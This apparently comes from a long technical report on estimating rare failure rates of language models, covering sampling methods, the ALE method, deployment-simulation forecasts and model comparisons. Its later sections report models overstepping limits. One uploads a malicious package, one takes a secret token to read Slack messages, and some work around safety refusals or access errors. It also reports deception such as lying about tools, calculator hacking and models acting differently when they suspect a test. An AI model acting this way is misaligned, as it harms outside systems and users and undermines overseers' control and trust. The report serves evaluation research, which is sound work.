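In the example, $W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$ is 0.00109 for high-risk prompts and 0.02224 for ordinary ones. High-risk prompts should therefore make up 4.7% of the set, or about 140 of the 3,000, which is still nine times their share of use. If ordinary prompts failed only once in 100,000, their value would fall to 0.00315 and about 770 prompts should be high-risk.

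| High-risk and ordinary prompts | Standard error if ordinary prompts fail 1 in 2,000 | Standard error if ordinary prompts fail 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 and 2,985, as in real use | 0.049 points | 0.029 points |
| 140 and 2,860 | 0.043 points | 0.011 points |
| 770 and 2,230 | 0.047 points | 0.0077 points |
| 1,000 and 2,000 | 0.050 points | 0.0078 points |

With ordinary failures at 1 in 2,000, the tester's 1,000 high-risk prompts made the overall estimate no more precise, since a plain random sample of 3,000 messages would have had the same standard error. Even the best split between ordinary and high-risk prompts would only match the precision of a random sample about 37% larger. With ordinary failures at 1 in 100,000, the best split would match a random sample about 14 times as large.

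In the second case, 2,230 ordinary prompts would almost certainly produce no failures, so a tester could not use them to distinguish a rate of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 1,000. The small standard errors in the last column apply only if the tester already has good evidence from elsewhere that ordinary failures are as rare as this case assumes.

For diagnosis, the 1,000 high-risk prompts are much more useful than 140. With 1,000, the tester can estimate the high-risk failure rate at between about 3.7% and 6.5%, and the developer has 50 failures to study. With 140, the tester would expect seven failures and an interval from roughly 2% to 10%. Detecting that a new model had halved the high-risk rate would take about 900 prompts per model. Testers should therefore build quite different sets for measuring the overall failure rate and for repairing the weakness, even for the same model and users.

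They differ less if some failures matter more than others. Suppose the tester wants to estimate total harm and counts each high-risk failure as ten times as bad as an ordinary one. That factor of ten multiplies the high-risk value in the allocation formula, and the best number of high-risk prompts rises from 140 to about 990. At 100 times as bad, it is about 2,490. The original split of 1,000 high-risk and 2,000 ordinary prompts is therefore close to ideal for a tester who counts high-risk failures as ten times as bad.

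However, high-risk prompts should make up a smaller share of the test set if their answers cost more to check. *Index-Assisted Stratified Sampling for Online Aggregation* (2026), a paper about database queries, shows that when strata cost different amounts to sample, each stratum's allocation should be divided by the square root of its cost per item. If high-risk answers are four times as expensive because a doctor has to check them, the tester should roughly halve the ratio of high-risk to ordinary prompts.

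### Allocating before the failure rates are known

Neyman allocation requires knowing the failure rates that the test is meant to find. *TS-Neyman* (2026) notes that in practice testers use the same samples to learn how much each stratum varies and to make the estimate, so they have to allocate in stages. A small first stage can mislead them. If the tester starts with 200 ordinary prompts, there is a 90% chance that none fail. If none fail, the estimated variation for that stratum is zero, and the formula assigns every remaining prompt to the high-risk stratum, which contributes almost none of the uncertainty. A cautious tester would instead use an upper bound on the ordinary failure rate.

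Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider Neyman allocation generally infeasible for monitoring deployed models, because estimating the variation within each stratum would take many labelled examples. They instead allocate samples in proportion to each stratum's size. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* supports this choice when little is known, because proportional allocation gives the tightest version of a guarantee that assumes nothing about how results vary within strata.

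A second, cheaper model can supply a rough guess. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a weaker model answer each question ten times and measured how much the meaning of its answers varied. They used this measure to sort the questions into five strata, drew more questions from the strata where the weaker model was less consistent, and had the stronger model answer only the selected questions. On four question sets, this reduced the squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling and saved an average of 22.9% of the labelling budget.

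This formula is much more conservative than pure Neyman allocation. It adds 0.75 to each stratum's estimated variation, which can't exceed 0.5, so apart from rounding, no stratum is sampled at more than 1.67 times the rate of another. That limits the gain, but also the damage when the weaker model is consistent on questions that are hard for the stronger one.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling extends the same correction from strata to individual prompts. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of prompt $x$ in real use, $Q(x)$ its probability in the test and $f(x)$ equal to 1 if the model fails and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is

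$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}.$$

In the example, high-risk prompts are a third of the test but 0.5% of use, so each high-risk failure counts as 0.015 and each ordinary failure as 1.49. The 50 high-risk failures add up to 0.75, and the single ordinary failure contributes about twice as much. Dividing the total by the 3,000 test prompts gives 0.075% again.

The method is right on average only if the test can include every kind of prompt that makes the model fail in use. If the tester had run only the 1,000 high-risk prompts, assuming that the model would not fail on any others, the estimate would be 0.025%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.018% to 0.032%. If ordinary prompts fail once in 2,000, the true rate is three times the estimate and far outside the interval, and the tester could not detect the error from the data.

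Including only a few prompts from the missing region is only slightly better. If 30 of the 3,000 prompts were ordinary, the test would have a 98.5% chance of finding no ordinary failures and again estimating a failure rate of about 0.025%. In the other 1.5% of runs, each ordinary failure would count as 99.5 failures, and the estimate would rise to about 3.3%. The average over many such tests would be correct, but almost every individual estimate would be badly wrong.

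The usual safeguard is defensive sampling, which draws a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the test from ordinary use and the rest from the targeted distribution. This caps each failure's weight at $1/\lambda$, so if a tenth of the set comes from ordinary use, no failure can have a weight above 10. But a small ordinary sample may still contain none of the rare failures.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report this problem in very small language models with one to four layers. They studied outputs that occurred on between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest outputs, earlier methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none, and so estimated the probability as zero. The best estimator also depended on how they penalised errors. When they penalised underestimates heavily, a method that tended to overestimate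 did best, which may suit someone auditing for catastrophic failures.

### Failure-prone sampling for reliable models

Importance sampling saves the most work when failures are rare and concentrated in a small part of the input space. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues tested this in May 2026 on school mathematics problems. They filled in different names and numbers in nine templates to make about 100,000 versions of each. Three fairly small models answered each version several times, and a wrong majority answer counted as a failure.

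The failures clustered around particular values. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. On a problem about sugar and water, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures occurred when the ratio included a single cup of water, which the model tended to convert into teaspoons unnecessarily.

The method finds such clusters automatically. It first draws values for the blanks at random, then makes the values that appear in failures somewhat more likely and draws again. After ten rounds, it mixes in some of the original distribution as a safeguard and reweights the failures to match the original frequencies.

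At best, the method needed 156 times fewer model runs than random sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template and a majority vote over 16 answers. With a vote over four answers, it saved almost nothing on the same model and template. The median saving was a factor of about 2.8 across all 52 combinations of model, template and number of votes that used the smallest safeguard. The method saved essentially nothing on a template where Gemini failed 2.6% of the time and its failures were spread out.

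The "five nines" in the title mean a failure rate of 0.001%. Kim and colleagues precisely measured rare failure rates that were mostly 10 to 100 times higher, between about 0.01% and 0.1%. These measurements still revealed differences between models. On one template, Qwen failed 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss, although all three models were right more than 99.9% of the time.

Kim and colleagues knew the exact probability of every problem because they had defined the templates, but nobody knows the probability that a parent will send a particular message about paracetamol. A company can avoid this problem by sampling from its logs. It could run a small classifier over the logged messages, select suspicious ones more often, record each message's chance of selection, and divide each failure by that chance. A probe that an expert wrote from scratch has no such probability, so a tester can't weight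 it to reflect ordinary use without further assumptions.

### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Other methods estimate a different kind of rare failure, where the model answers the same prompt badly once in thousands of tries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* sampled from a version of the model steered towards harm and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling.

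*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, October 2026) estimates how often a rare failure occurs by exploiting the fine-tuning that made it rare. In the main example, Qwen3-8B completes a program that compares two secret codes. A plain equality test can leak information through its running time, so a safe program takes the same time whatever the codes are. Fine-tuning made the model choose the unsafe version less often, but directly measuring the rates before and after took a few hundred thousand answers.

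ALE has three steps:

1. **Amplify.** At each word, the software compares the probabilities given by the models before and after fine-tuning, and samples from a mixture that reverses the change. If $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{after}}$ are those probabilities, the mixture is proportional to $p_{\text{before}}^{\,1+\alpha}\,p_{\text{after}}^{\,-\alpha}$. Setting $\alpha$ to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and 0 the earlier one, and larger values make the failure more common.
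2. **Locate.** The software generates answers at many values of $\alpha$ without grading them. From how far they drift from the earlier model's, it picks a value where the failure should be common but still rising steadily.
3. **Estimate.** A grader checks 1,024 answers at that value. Their failure rate gives one point, and the word probabilities of the failed answers show how fast the rate is changing with $\alpha$. Assuming that the logarithm of the rate keeps changing at that speed, the software extends a straight line back to the two real models.

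In the example, the model failed on 124 of the 1,024 amplified answers, enough to calculate the slope. Across 41 test cases, all with Qwen3-8B and short pieces of code, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, including some for failures as rare as a few in 100,000.

The straight line is a strong assumption, and Reichherzer and colleagues compared it with importance sampling, which doesn't assume a straight line. They reweighted the failures in ALE's batch and tried a version that used extra graded answers to choose where to sample. The table gives four of the twelve cases that involved writing whole functions. Each estimate is divided by the directly measured rate, so 1 is perfect. "Failures covered" is the share of the real model's failing programs that also turned up in the amplified batch.

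| Directly measured failure rate | Failures covered | ALE's straight line | Importance sampling, ALE's batch | Importance sampling, extra grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| 0.39% | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| 2.9% | 99% | 1.16 | 1.02 | 0.97 |

In the first row, the amplified model failed in different ways from the real one. Importance sampling gave a rate more than 60 times too low, and its 95% interval was narrow but far from the true rate, running from 0.008 to 0.020 times that rate for ALE's batch. This is the missing-region problem again, with programs instead of prompts. Where coverage was nearly complete, importance sampling was usually the more accurate method. But the researchers could calculate coverage only because they had already measured the real failures by brute force, which ordinary users of the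 method would want to avoid.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of a separate amplified one. They pause the model partway through its answers, copy the unfinished answers that seem headed for a failure, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights to compensate. They prove that the estimate is right on average however they group the unfinished answers, though poor grouping makes it less precise.

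These methods estimate how often a model fails on given prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise failure rate for one wording of a dosing question is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another parent's wording. The tester still needs a representative sample of prompts, and weights for the strata.

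### Whether clever sampling beats random sampling

Papers that introduce a sampling method tend to show cases where it works. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) provides a more independent check. It compares 13 ways of choosing test cases on 17 models that classify computer code, for example by deciding whether it contains a security flaw. Each method chose 200 cases, and every run was repeated 30 times. The table shows results for recognising duplicate code. Every method in it except random sampling is guided by the model's confidence in its own answers.

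| Method | Typical error in estimated accuracy | Failures found in 200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2.5 points | 41 |
| Strata with Neyman allocation | 4.7 points | 51 |
| Strata spread evenly over the confidence scores | 1.9 points | 42 |
| Sampling that favours low confidence (RHC-Sampling) | 9.1 points | 83 |

The method that found twice as many failures as random sampling gave an estimate more than three times worse, even though it corrected for the unequal sampling. The method with the best estimate found hardly any more failures than random sampling.

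Neyman allocation also did worse than random sampling on the other two tasks when it relied on confidence. It beat random sampling on all three when Asgari and colleagues replaced confidence with a measure of how unusual each case looked compared with the training data. Confidence probably worked poorly because a model can be confidently wrong, in which case the formula takes too few samples from a stratum with many failures.

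The models in this study failed on between 1% and 58% of cases. Sampling schemes help less at these rates than when failures are very rare, so the results don't contradict Kim and colleagues. They are a good reason to test a scheme on old results, where the failure rate on the full set is already known, before relying on it.

Combining strata with importance sampling is somewhat safer. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro fixed the number of cases drawn from each stratum and favoured suspicious cases only within a stratum. With 50 cases from a breast cancer data set, plain importance sampling was 8% less efficient than random sampling, while the combination was 65% more efficient. But on a set of handwritten digits, plain importance sampling did better than the combination.

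### What weighting cannot repair

All these corrections depend on a link between the test prompts and the prompts the model receives in use. Kaur's warning about clean runs also applies here. Without an assumption that links the two sets of prompts, a run with no failures doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate in use.

In the running example, suppose the model had passed all 1,000 high-risk prompts. That would put an upper bound of about 0.3% on its failure rate for high-risk messages, but it would not rule out failure on every one of the other 99.5% of messages. Other evidence about ordinary use is the reason nobody would believe this of a working chatbot, and the tester should state that evidence.

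One quantitative linking assumption is that no kind of prompt is more than $M$ times as common in use as in the test. The failure rate in use is then at most $M$ times the rate under the test distribution. A run of 520 prompts with no failures limits the rate under the test distribution to 0.57%, so with $M$ equal to 10, the limit for use is 5.7%. To defend a value of $M$, the tester has to compare the test with a sample of real traffic. If the test leaves out a kind of prompt that occurs in use, $M$ is infinite.

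The test prompts in each stratum must also represent the real messages in that stratum. The estimate of 0.075% assumes that the 1,000 high-risk prompts are a random sample of high-risk messages. If they were instead trick questions written to make the model fail, and the model fails on only 0.5% of the plain questions parents ask, the high-risk contribution would be 0.0025% instead of 0.025%. Weighting the trick questions' failure rate by the category's 0.5% share of messages corrects for how common the category is, but not for how much the trick questions differ from what parents ask.

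Sometimes the test prompts don't belong in the stratum. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) discusses a study in which attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often on prompts about political activities, over 80% of the time. The paper argues that this conclusion is misleading because the test prompts did not accurately represent requests that would break OpenAI's rules.

A random sample of real traffic avoids most of these assumptions because the prompts already occur in the right proportions. When Williams and colleagues forecast how often new models would produce forbidden content, a random sample worked better than deliberately difficult production prompts in six of nine categories.

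### Unknown weights and separate scores

Outside testers seldom know what share of messages is high-risk. Estimates of the political share of chatbot conversations ranged from 0.5% to 3.9%, depending on the source and the definition. If the high-risk share were equally uncertain, the failure rate in the example would be between 0.075% and 0.24%, before accounting for sampling error.

A company with logs can largely remove this uncertainty. If it correctly classifies 10,000 random messages and finds that 50 are high-risk, the remaining uncertainty about the share adds only about 0.0001 points to the failure rate's standard error of about 0.050 points. But the classifier must be very accurate. One that catches 90% of high-risk messages but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones would put the share at 1.4%, nearly three times too high, unless the company corrects for its errors as it would for a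 grader's.

When the share of high-risk messages is unknown, a tester can publish the failure rate for each stratum and let readers apply their own weights. A pharmacy could then calculate the overall failure rate for a product where 20% of messages are high-risk, which is about 1.04% in the example. This works only if the messages within each stratum are similar across products.

Separate scores are also necessary when failures in one stratum do much more harm than in another. Suppose 0.5% of messages are high-risk, and a new model fails on 10% of those, up from 5%, and on 0.02% of ordinary messages, down from 0.05%. Its weighted failure rate is 0.070%, slightly better than the old model's 0.075%, even though it fails twice as often on high-risk messages. The weighted rate helps predict the total number of failures, but a release decision should also depend on the high-risk rate, reported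 with its own count and interval.

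## Checking test results against what happens after release

A failure rate for ordinary use is a forecast, and a developer that releases the model can find out whether it was right. Williams and colleagues did this for OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They compared forecasts from a random sample of conversations with forecasts from prompts chosen for being difficult, which makes their study the most direct test so far of the two kinds of set. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

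1. Software samples user messages, with the conversation before each, from the current model's traffic.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of failure that nobody has tracked before.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the grading instructions and take the failure rate among the simulated replies as the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders check the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

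About 700,000 of the conversations in the study came from GPT-5.4 after its release. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involve forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment or help with violence. Most of the other nine involve misleading the user, for example by inventing the output of a tool or claiming to have finished a task. All 20 kinds were rare in GPT-5.4's real traffic, occurring in about 2 to 322 of every 100,000 replies.

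### The competing forecasts

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two other forecasts. One was that each failure would stay as common as it was under the previous model. The other was based on OpenAI's challenging prompts, which are production conversations on which earlier models had failed. OpenAI relies on these prompts for its launch decisions.

To turn failure rates on the challenging prompts into forecasts for ordinary use, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the results of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2,

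$$\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta,$$

where $x$ is the failure rate on the challenging prompts and $q$ is the rate in production. Putting GPT-5.4's value of $x$ into the formula gave the forecast. Three models provide only three points for each line, and the challenging prompts cover only nine of the 20 categories.

The planned statistical tests scored each forecast $p$ against the observed rate $\hat\theta$ with

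$$-\left[\hat\theta \log p + (1-\hat\theta)\log(1-p)\right].$$

A lower score means the forecast assigned a higher probability to what happened. The score rises steeply when something happens that the forecast had given a probability near zero.

The timing of the forecasts affects how much the tests prove. Williams and colleagues filed a first set on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found and corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures. The table gives the probability that the simulation would show an average advantage at least as large as the one observed if it were no better than the other forecast.

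| Forecasts | Against no change | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after release, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls the GPT-5.4 predictions pre-registered, which is accurate only in the sense that the team committed to them before seeing the outcomes. The team's pre-release forecasts did not clearly beat either alternative, and Williams and colleagues say the corrected result against the challenging prompts should not count as confirmation.

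### Predicting which failures will become more common

Someone deciding whether to release a model may care most about which failures will increase. Williams and colleagues had 27 changes to predict, across three successive releases and nine categories of forbidden content. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). When the researchers included the categories that the challenging prompts do not cover, the simulation's accuracy on changes of this size was 84%.

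The simulation's advantage rests on few cases. In five of the 13, the simulation was right and the challenging prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. If the methods were equally good, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Three of the five cases concern extremism. No model had failed on any of the challenging prompts about extremism, so those prompts could not predict a change in either direction, and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as a miss. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7.

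However, the challenging prompts can miss differences that appear in real use. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 tied on extremist content, but after release GPT-5.4 produced it more than five times as often, at 4.6 per 100,000 replies compared with 0.8. Because both rates were very low, chance may explain part of the increase.

For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times, which is not much better than guessing. Small changes are hard to forecast, but they matter less to a release decision.

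### Predicting how often failures will occur

For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast failures more accurately than the challenging prompts in six of their nine shared categories. The table shows how much the forecasts could differ, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, challenging prompts | GPT-5.4, simulation | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.9 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
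| Harassment | 56.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | – | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | – | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | – | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The row on non-violent wrongdoing shows how a targeted set can mislead someone estimating how often a model fails in use. GPT-5.2 had failed 7.7% of the challenging prompts in this category, while GPT-5.4 passed them all. Based on that improvement, the fitted line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was about 16 times as high. Developers had evidently fixed the known cases, or most of what made them hard, without much effect on the failures users encounter.

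OpenAI reports that the simulation's typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5 across all the releases. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, a forecast of no change would probably have a high correlation too, because some failures are over a hundred times as common as others and tend to stay so.

The forecast of no change was harder to beat. The simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The average depends heavily on one category, fabricated facts, where the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise. Without that category, the simulation would have had the better average. The researchers had also miscopied GPT-5.2's rate in this category as 74 instead of 267.7, which favoured the simulation until they corrected it.

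The simulation predicted the rate after release better than the previous rate did in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It did better in only 3 of the 9 categories that changed less, as expected, because a forecast of no change is close when little changes. Nobody knows before release which categories will change more, so a sensible way to use the method is to start from the previous rate and investigate any large change the simulation predicts.

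The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. This failure first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer relying on this forecast would have expected the problem to nearly disappear, but its rate tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far developers can rely on the current method.

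### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the new model's users write different messages from the old model's users, or because the simulated environment differs from the live product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on conversations from its own users. If $F$ is the original forecast, $S$ the simulated rate on the new conversations and $R$ the real rate, then

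$$\frac{F}{R} = \frac{F}{S} \times \frac{S}{R}.$$

The rates in the first ratio differ only in the conversations used, and those in the second differ only in the environment. Suppose the real rate is 30 per 100,000, the simulation gives 10 on new conversations, and the original forecast was 12. Using old conversations raised the forecast by a factor of 1.2, and the simulated environment lowered it by a factor of three. The errors partly cancel, leaving the forecast 2.5 times too low.

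If the test environment had matched the live product perfectly, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that most of the mismatch came from generating replies with different software from the live product's, a problem they have since fixed. Differences in tool results are harder to fix because a web search or a file may return something different on the day of the test.

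This suggests that logged conversations stay useful for building realistic test sets from one model to the next. But all these models were similar products from one company, released within seven months. A new tool, or a model that people start to trust with different work, could change what users write much more.

A developer can look for environment errors before release by simulating the model already in use and comparing the result with its known failure rate. In the harassment category, GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 37.6 per 100,000 replies and its real rate was 56.0. Raising the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 in the same proportion would have given 54, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. Across the nine forbidden-content categories, the same correction would have helped less, cutting the typical error only from a factor of about 1.48 to 1.39 and making four forecasts worse. A mismatch is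 therefore more useful as a warning of environment errors than as a formula for adjusting the forecast.

### Looking for failures nobody has named

The audit in the third step is meant to find failures that nobody expected. Williams and colleagues ran it on simulated conversations for GPT-5.1 and found that it would have exposed calculator hacking before release. They did this in hindsight, and calculator hacking was common for such a failure, so the result is only weak evidence that the audit would find something subtler.

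For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misleading or unauthorised behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. They calculated that threshold by assuming that their audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times in the 700,000 conversations. A failure with a true rate of 0.00286% would be expected to appear about 20 times, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten new kinds of failure at that rate, the chance of missing any of them because it appeared fewer than ten times would be at most 5%.

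The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations. How reassuring this is depends on the assumption that the audit would detect every failure that appeared ten times. A developer could test that assumption by planting ten examples of an unfamiliar failure in the data and checking whether the audit detects them.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 WildChat conversations to see what outside testers could do without OpenAI's logs. The average forecast for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using recent production data. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This accuracy is useful for spotting large differences but is a weak basis for choosing between two similar models.

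Sheahan and Carroll give somewhat different figures in their June 2026 blog post because they also included GPT-5 and the older o3. They found that 95% of WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. A forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 replies could therefore mean a real rate anywhere from about 1 to about 110 per 100,000. That range is too wide for many decisions, but the forecast can still distinguish a failure that happens daily to many users from one that hardly ever happens.

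WildChat prompts did reproduce some failures that are particular to one model. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on these prompts at a rate similar to its rate in real use, even though users had written them to older models that could not have shown this behavior.

For six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the other categories. Yet they report an average error of only 3.6 times across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. The two figures must come from different ways of averaging, so the finding that WildChat does worse on these failures is more reliable than the factor of 37.

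External testers also usually cannot see a model's full written reasoning, which helps a grader tell a lie from a mistake. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error for misalignment from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 in the paper, a difference that could be due to chance, and from 3.6 to 4.0 in the blog post. Without the reasoning, it is hard to tell whether a model had doubts to hide, and forecasts of concealed uncertainty worsened most, with errors roughly tripling.

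### Why ordinary chats and a targeted audit agreed

WildChat prompts can also be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of the prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They then compared the resulting ranking of models with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one model stages long, artificial conversations designed to draw out serious misbehaviour, such as deception or resistance to oversight.

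The two tests had 11 models in common and ranked them almost identically. The rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs were in the same order on both tests. This is surprising because one test is a set of mostly brief everyday chats and the other is a set of elaborate traps.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and do not choose between them. A model's behaviour in ordinary conversations may reflect a general tendency that also affects how it behaves when the stakes are high. If so, realistic prompts that are easy to run could give some evidence about dangerous behaviour that they never directly test. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend heavily on common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily. In that case, both tests measure everyday quality, and neither ranking provides much information about the rare disasters that Petri is meant to look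 for.

A tester should probably assume the second explanation until someone shows otherwise, because it is less comforting. Comparing WildChat's results with Petri's scores for single behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, would help decide between the two. Release dates could also explain part of the agreement. If newer models do better on both tests, the rankings will match even where the tests measure different things.

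Two smaller problems could affect the comparison itself. Sheahan and Carroll had to infer the identities of some models in Petri's published chart from their release dates. The judge was also an OpenAI model, which may have favoured models trained under the same policies. Using o3 as the judge instead hardly changed the order, but o3 is an OpenAI model too.

### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

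OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has less than a one in ten chance of containing it. But ChatGPT users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so a failure that occurred once in ten million messages would have happened about 1,800 times a week.

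Sampling suspicious conversations more often could lower this limit, but not for failures that depend on a tool the previous model did not have.

In four incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026, its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Their task was to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were not.

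The four incidents involved seven runs. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, many from training and testing, and found no other cases as serious. A random sample of a million of those transcripts would have had about a 1.4% chance of including any of the seven.

However, the situation itself was rare. When Anthropic recreated it artificially, with an impossible task and what looked like an open internet connection, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. A targeted probe could therefore have found the weakness quickly, but Anthropic's auditing before release had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about what was real.

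Anthropic warns against reading the new percentages as rates in deployment. The auditing tool is designed to provoke misbehaviour, and nobody knows how often such situations arise in real use. The models may also have correctly recognised the rebuilt situation as a simulation. Every newer model that acted harmfully had written that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic also replayed the original transcripts, letting newer models take over just before the harmful steps. This resembles deployment simulation, but Anthropic does not consider it a reliable way to predict the newer models' behavior, because they were continuing another model's actions, usually for only one turn. Williams and colleagues, by contrast, found in early experiments that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. The conclusions probably differ because one more reply in a chat leaves little room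 for models to diverge, while the runs in the incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. A model that made different choices in the first hour might never have reached the point where the newer models took over.

### Using both kinds of evidence before a release

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, presents targeted tests alongside a simulation. The targeted tests put the model in situations where it might ignore a restriction. In the simulation, Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each continued the same 54,218 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A monitor flagged behaviour as severe if a reasonable user would not expect it and would strongly object to it.

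| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get round a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks an off-limits service during an extremely hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causes harm in workplace tasks, without added safety instructions | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Severe flag in simulated Codex use | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Every row favours Astra, but the rows measure different things. The simulation still produced 34 severe flags for Astra, compared with 73 for Sol, so the two zeros don't show that the model had stopped crossing boundaries. In one case, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra was also flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, which a reader would miss by looking only at the overall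 improvement.

The simulation also gives a smaller estimate of the improvement. Flags fell 53%, from 73 to 34, with a 95% interval of about 30% to 69% if the two models' flags are independent. OpenAI treats the simulation as extra evidence about its own internal use, since outside customers give the model different work.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 combines a targeted audit with monitoring of Mythos 5.1's actual use inside the company. The audit found Mythos 5.1 slightly worse behaved overall than Claude Opus 5 and better behaved than Mythos 5. The monitoring found the model working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored replies. Monitoring actual use avoids the errors of a simulated environment, but any harm the model does is real, and employees are not typical users.

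OpenAI's own hacking test found no attacks by Astra, but a closely related test by the UK AI Security Institute did. The institute built a simulated hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The zero-failure result on OpenAI's test was therefore a poor guide to results on the institute's. The institute adds that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, and that it is unclear how much this affected its behavior.

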